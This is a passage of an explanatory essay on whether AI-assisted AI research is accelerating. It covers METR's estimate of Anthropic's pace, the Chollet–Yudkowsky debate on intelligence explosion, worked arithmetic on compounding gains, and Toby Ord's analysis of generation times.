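METR published the most detailed outside estimate on 5 November 2026, after examining internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) reports that by October 2026, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own benchmarks, they were improving 1.9 times as fast. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, mostly as an assistant to people.

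This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's statement in August, because METR compared the pace with an earlier period, not with the same period without AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the rise, the pace would have been about 1.2 without AI's extra help. AI would then have made progress about 1.6 times as fast, which is less than double.

METR also warned that its estimate may be too high, because the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check and progress during the earlier period may have been unusually slow. For the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but says the details are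 commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that outsiders' evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose tracking other signs of automation, such as how much of a laboratory's research spending goes to capital rather than labour.

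### Chollet and Yudkowsky

These laboratories employ many people and build on decades of other people's work. The AI researcher François Chollet thinks this matters a great deal. In a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, he argued roughly as follows:

1. Billions of human brains have existed, and none has designed an intelligence greater than its own.
2. If a single brain could do this in one lifetime, it would have happened by now.
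3. Civilisation as a whole, which accumulates knowledge over thousands of years, may eventually build a superhuman AI.
4. That AI will be no more able to design something greater than itself than any one of us is.

The first step is true so far, but the second doesn't follow. Nearly all of those brains belonged to people who had no computers and weren't trying to design an intelligence. By the same reasoning, someone in 1900 could have concluded that people would never build an aeroplane.

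The fourth step compares one AI with one person, but laboratories run many AIs at once. According to Mint, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. The agents also start with much of the knowledge that people have written down.

Yudkowsky replied to the essay in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He didn't see why it should matter whether an intelligence is an individual, since a hundred agents coherently pursuing a goal would have the same practical consequences as one agent pursuing it. He also questioned whether a system always needs a civilisation to learn from. Human Go players depend on centuries of recorded games and on stronger opponents, yet AlphaGo Zero surpassed them after three days of playing against itself. He added that humanity taught itself in a similar way, with no other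 civilisation to learn from.

The comparison with Go is weaker than Yudkowsky suggests, because scientists have nothing as reliable as the rules of Go for judging a theory. But he is right that Chollet's argument doesn't rule out an AI that improves with the help of a wider system. Chollet accepts that civilisation can produce something more intelligent than any of its members.

Chollet also made a better argument, that self-improving systems run into bottlenecks and diminishing returns. Science, for example, has for centuries used its discoveries to make more discoveries. He thought its rate of progress had stayed about the same, even though the number of scientists had grown enormously, because new discoveries keep getting harder to make.

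### When gains compound

Whether the loop speeds up depends on which grows faster, the productivity of researchers or the difficulty of the next improvement. Suppose it takes a laboratory 12 months to develop a model that makes its researchers 1.5 times as productive. If the next improvement is 1.3 times as hard, it takes

12 × 1.3/1.5 = 10.4 months.

If it is 1.7 times as hard, it takes 13.6 months. The table continues both cases with the same ratios.

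| Round | Months if each round is 1.3 times as hard | Months if each round is 1.7 times as hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 10.4 | 13.6 |
| 3 | 9.0 | 15.4 |
| 4 | 7.8 | 17.5 |
| 5 | 6.8 | 19.8 |
| 6 | 5.9 | 22.4 |

The six rounds take 52 months in the first case and 101 in the second, even though AI helps researchers equally in both. Without that help, the second round in the harder case would take over 20 months. So AI can speed up research a great deal while each new model still takes longer to develop than the last.

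Cunningham and colleagues estimated which case is closer to the truth. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI speeds up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as staff and computers. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Their condition is

r × e × 6.5 > 1.

Here r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so r is about 1. The number 6.5 comes from the observed relationship between training compute and the index, which implies that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The value of e, the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the index, is unknown. The condition holds if e is greater than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

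If r is 1, a laboratory has to double its research effort each time efficiency doubles just to keep the same pace. At about 15% per point, a gain of 4.5 points provides this doubling.

The estimate of the actual value uses the fourfold gain in productivity that Anthropic's staff reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was still unclear. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 ≈ 4. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency would increase research effort only about 1.5 times, which is not enough to keep up.

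Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and its result could be too high or too low. They think the staff's estimate is too high, which would put the true value further below 15%. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models probably add more per point than earlier ones. The calculation also leaves out the revenue from better models, which pays for more computers to train still better ones.

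An acceleration could also be short and end by itself if AI can improve only part of the training process. Suppose training has two parts that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only the second. Making that part ten times as efficient reduces the total from 100 units to 55. Making it ten times as efficient again saves only another 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making existing software run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

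### The time each round takes

If the pattern in the first column of the table continued forever, all the rounds together would take 12/(1 − 1.3/1.5) = 90 months. Infinitely many improvements would fit into seven and a half years. The philosopher Toby Ord examines when this could happen in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He calls the time needed to go round the loop once the generation time, and proves that capability becomes infinite at a finite date only if two conditions hold:

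- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The improvements add up to an infinite total.

The first condition is met if each round takes half as long as the last, as in Yudkowsky's scenario of ever faster computers, because the total time is then finite. But the total can grow without limit even when every round is shorter than the last, as it does if the nth round takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on). Large improvements can't make up for this, because only finitely many rounds happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount.

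Nobody expects an infinite result, and Ord thinks the first condition would fail long before that point. An agent can change the software around a model in seconds, but such changes would soon stop helping if the model stayed the same. Developing a better training method takes months, and replacing the machines that print computer chips can take decades. AI could shorten these times, but probably not to almost nothing.

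If no round could take less than six months, the rounds in the first column would shorten until the sixth and then stay at six months. Productivity would then multiply by 2.25 each year if each round still made researchers 1.5 times as productive. This is extremely fast, but it is ordinary exponential growth. Ord considers a similar course plausible, in which progress accelerates, settles at a much faster exponential rate, and then levels off as capability approaches some limit.

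It would be hard to tell from inside which phase had begun. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks progress is unlikely to stall because no flattening is visible so far. But a curve that will later flatten can look exponential in its early stages. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can't establish whether growth will become infinite, since that depends on how the process behaves later. Similarly, the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues can suggest whether progress is accelerating now, but not how long any acceleration would last. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times.

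The loop can matter even if its gains don't compound. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up never grew, a decade of progress would still take only a year. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, the same progress would take five years.
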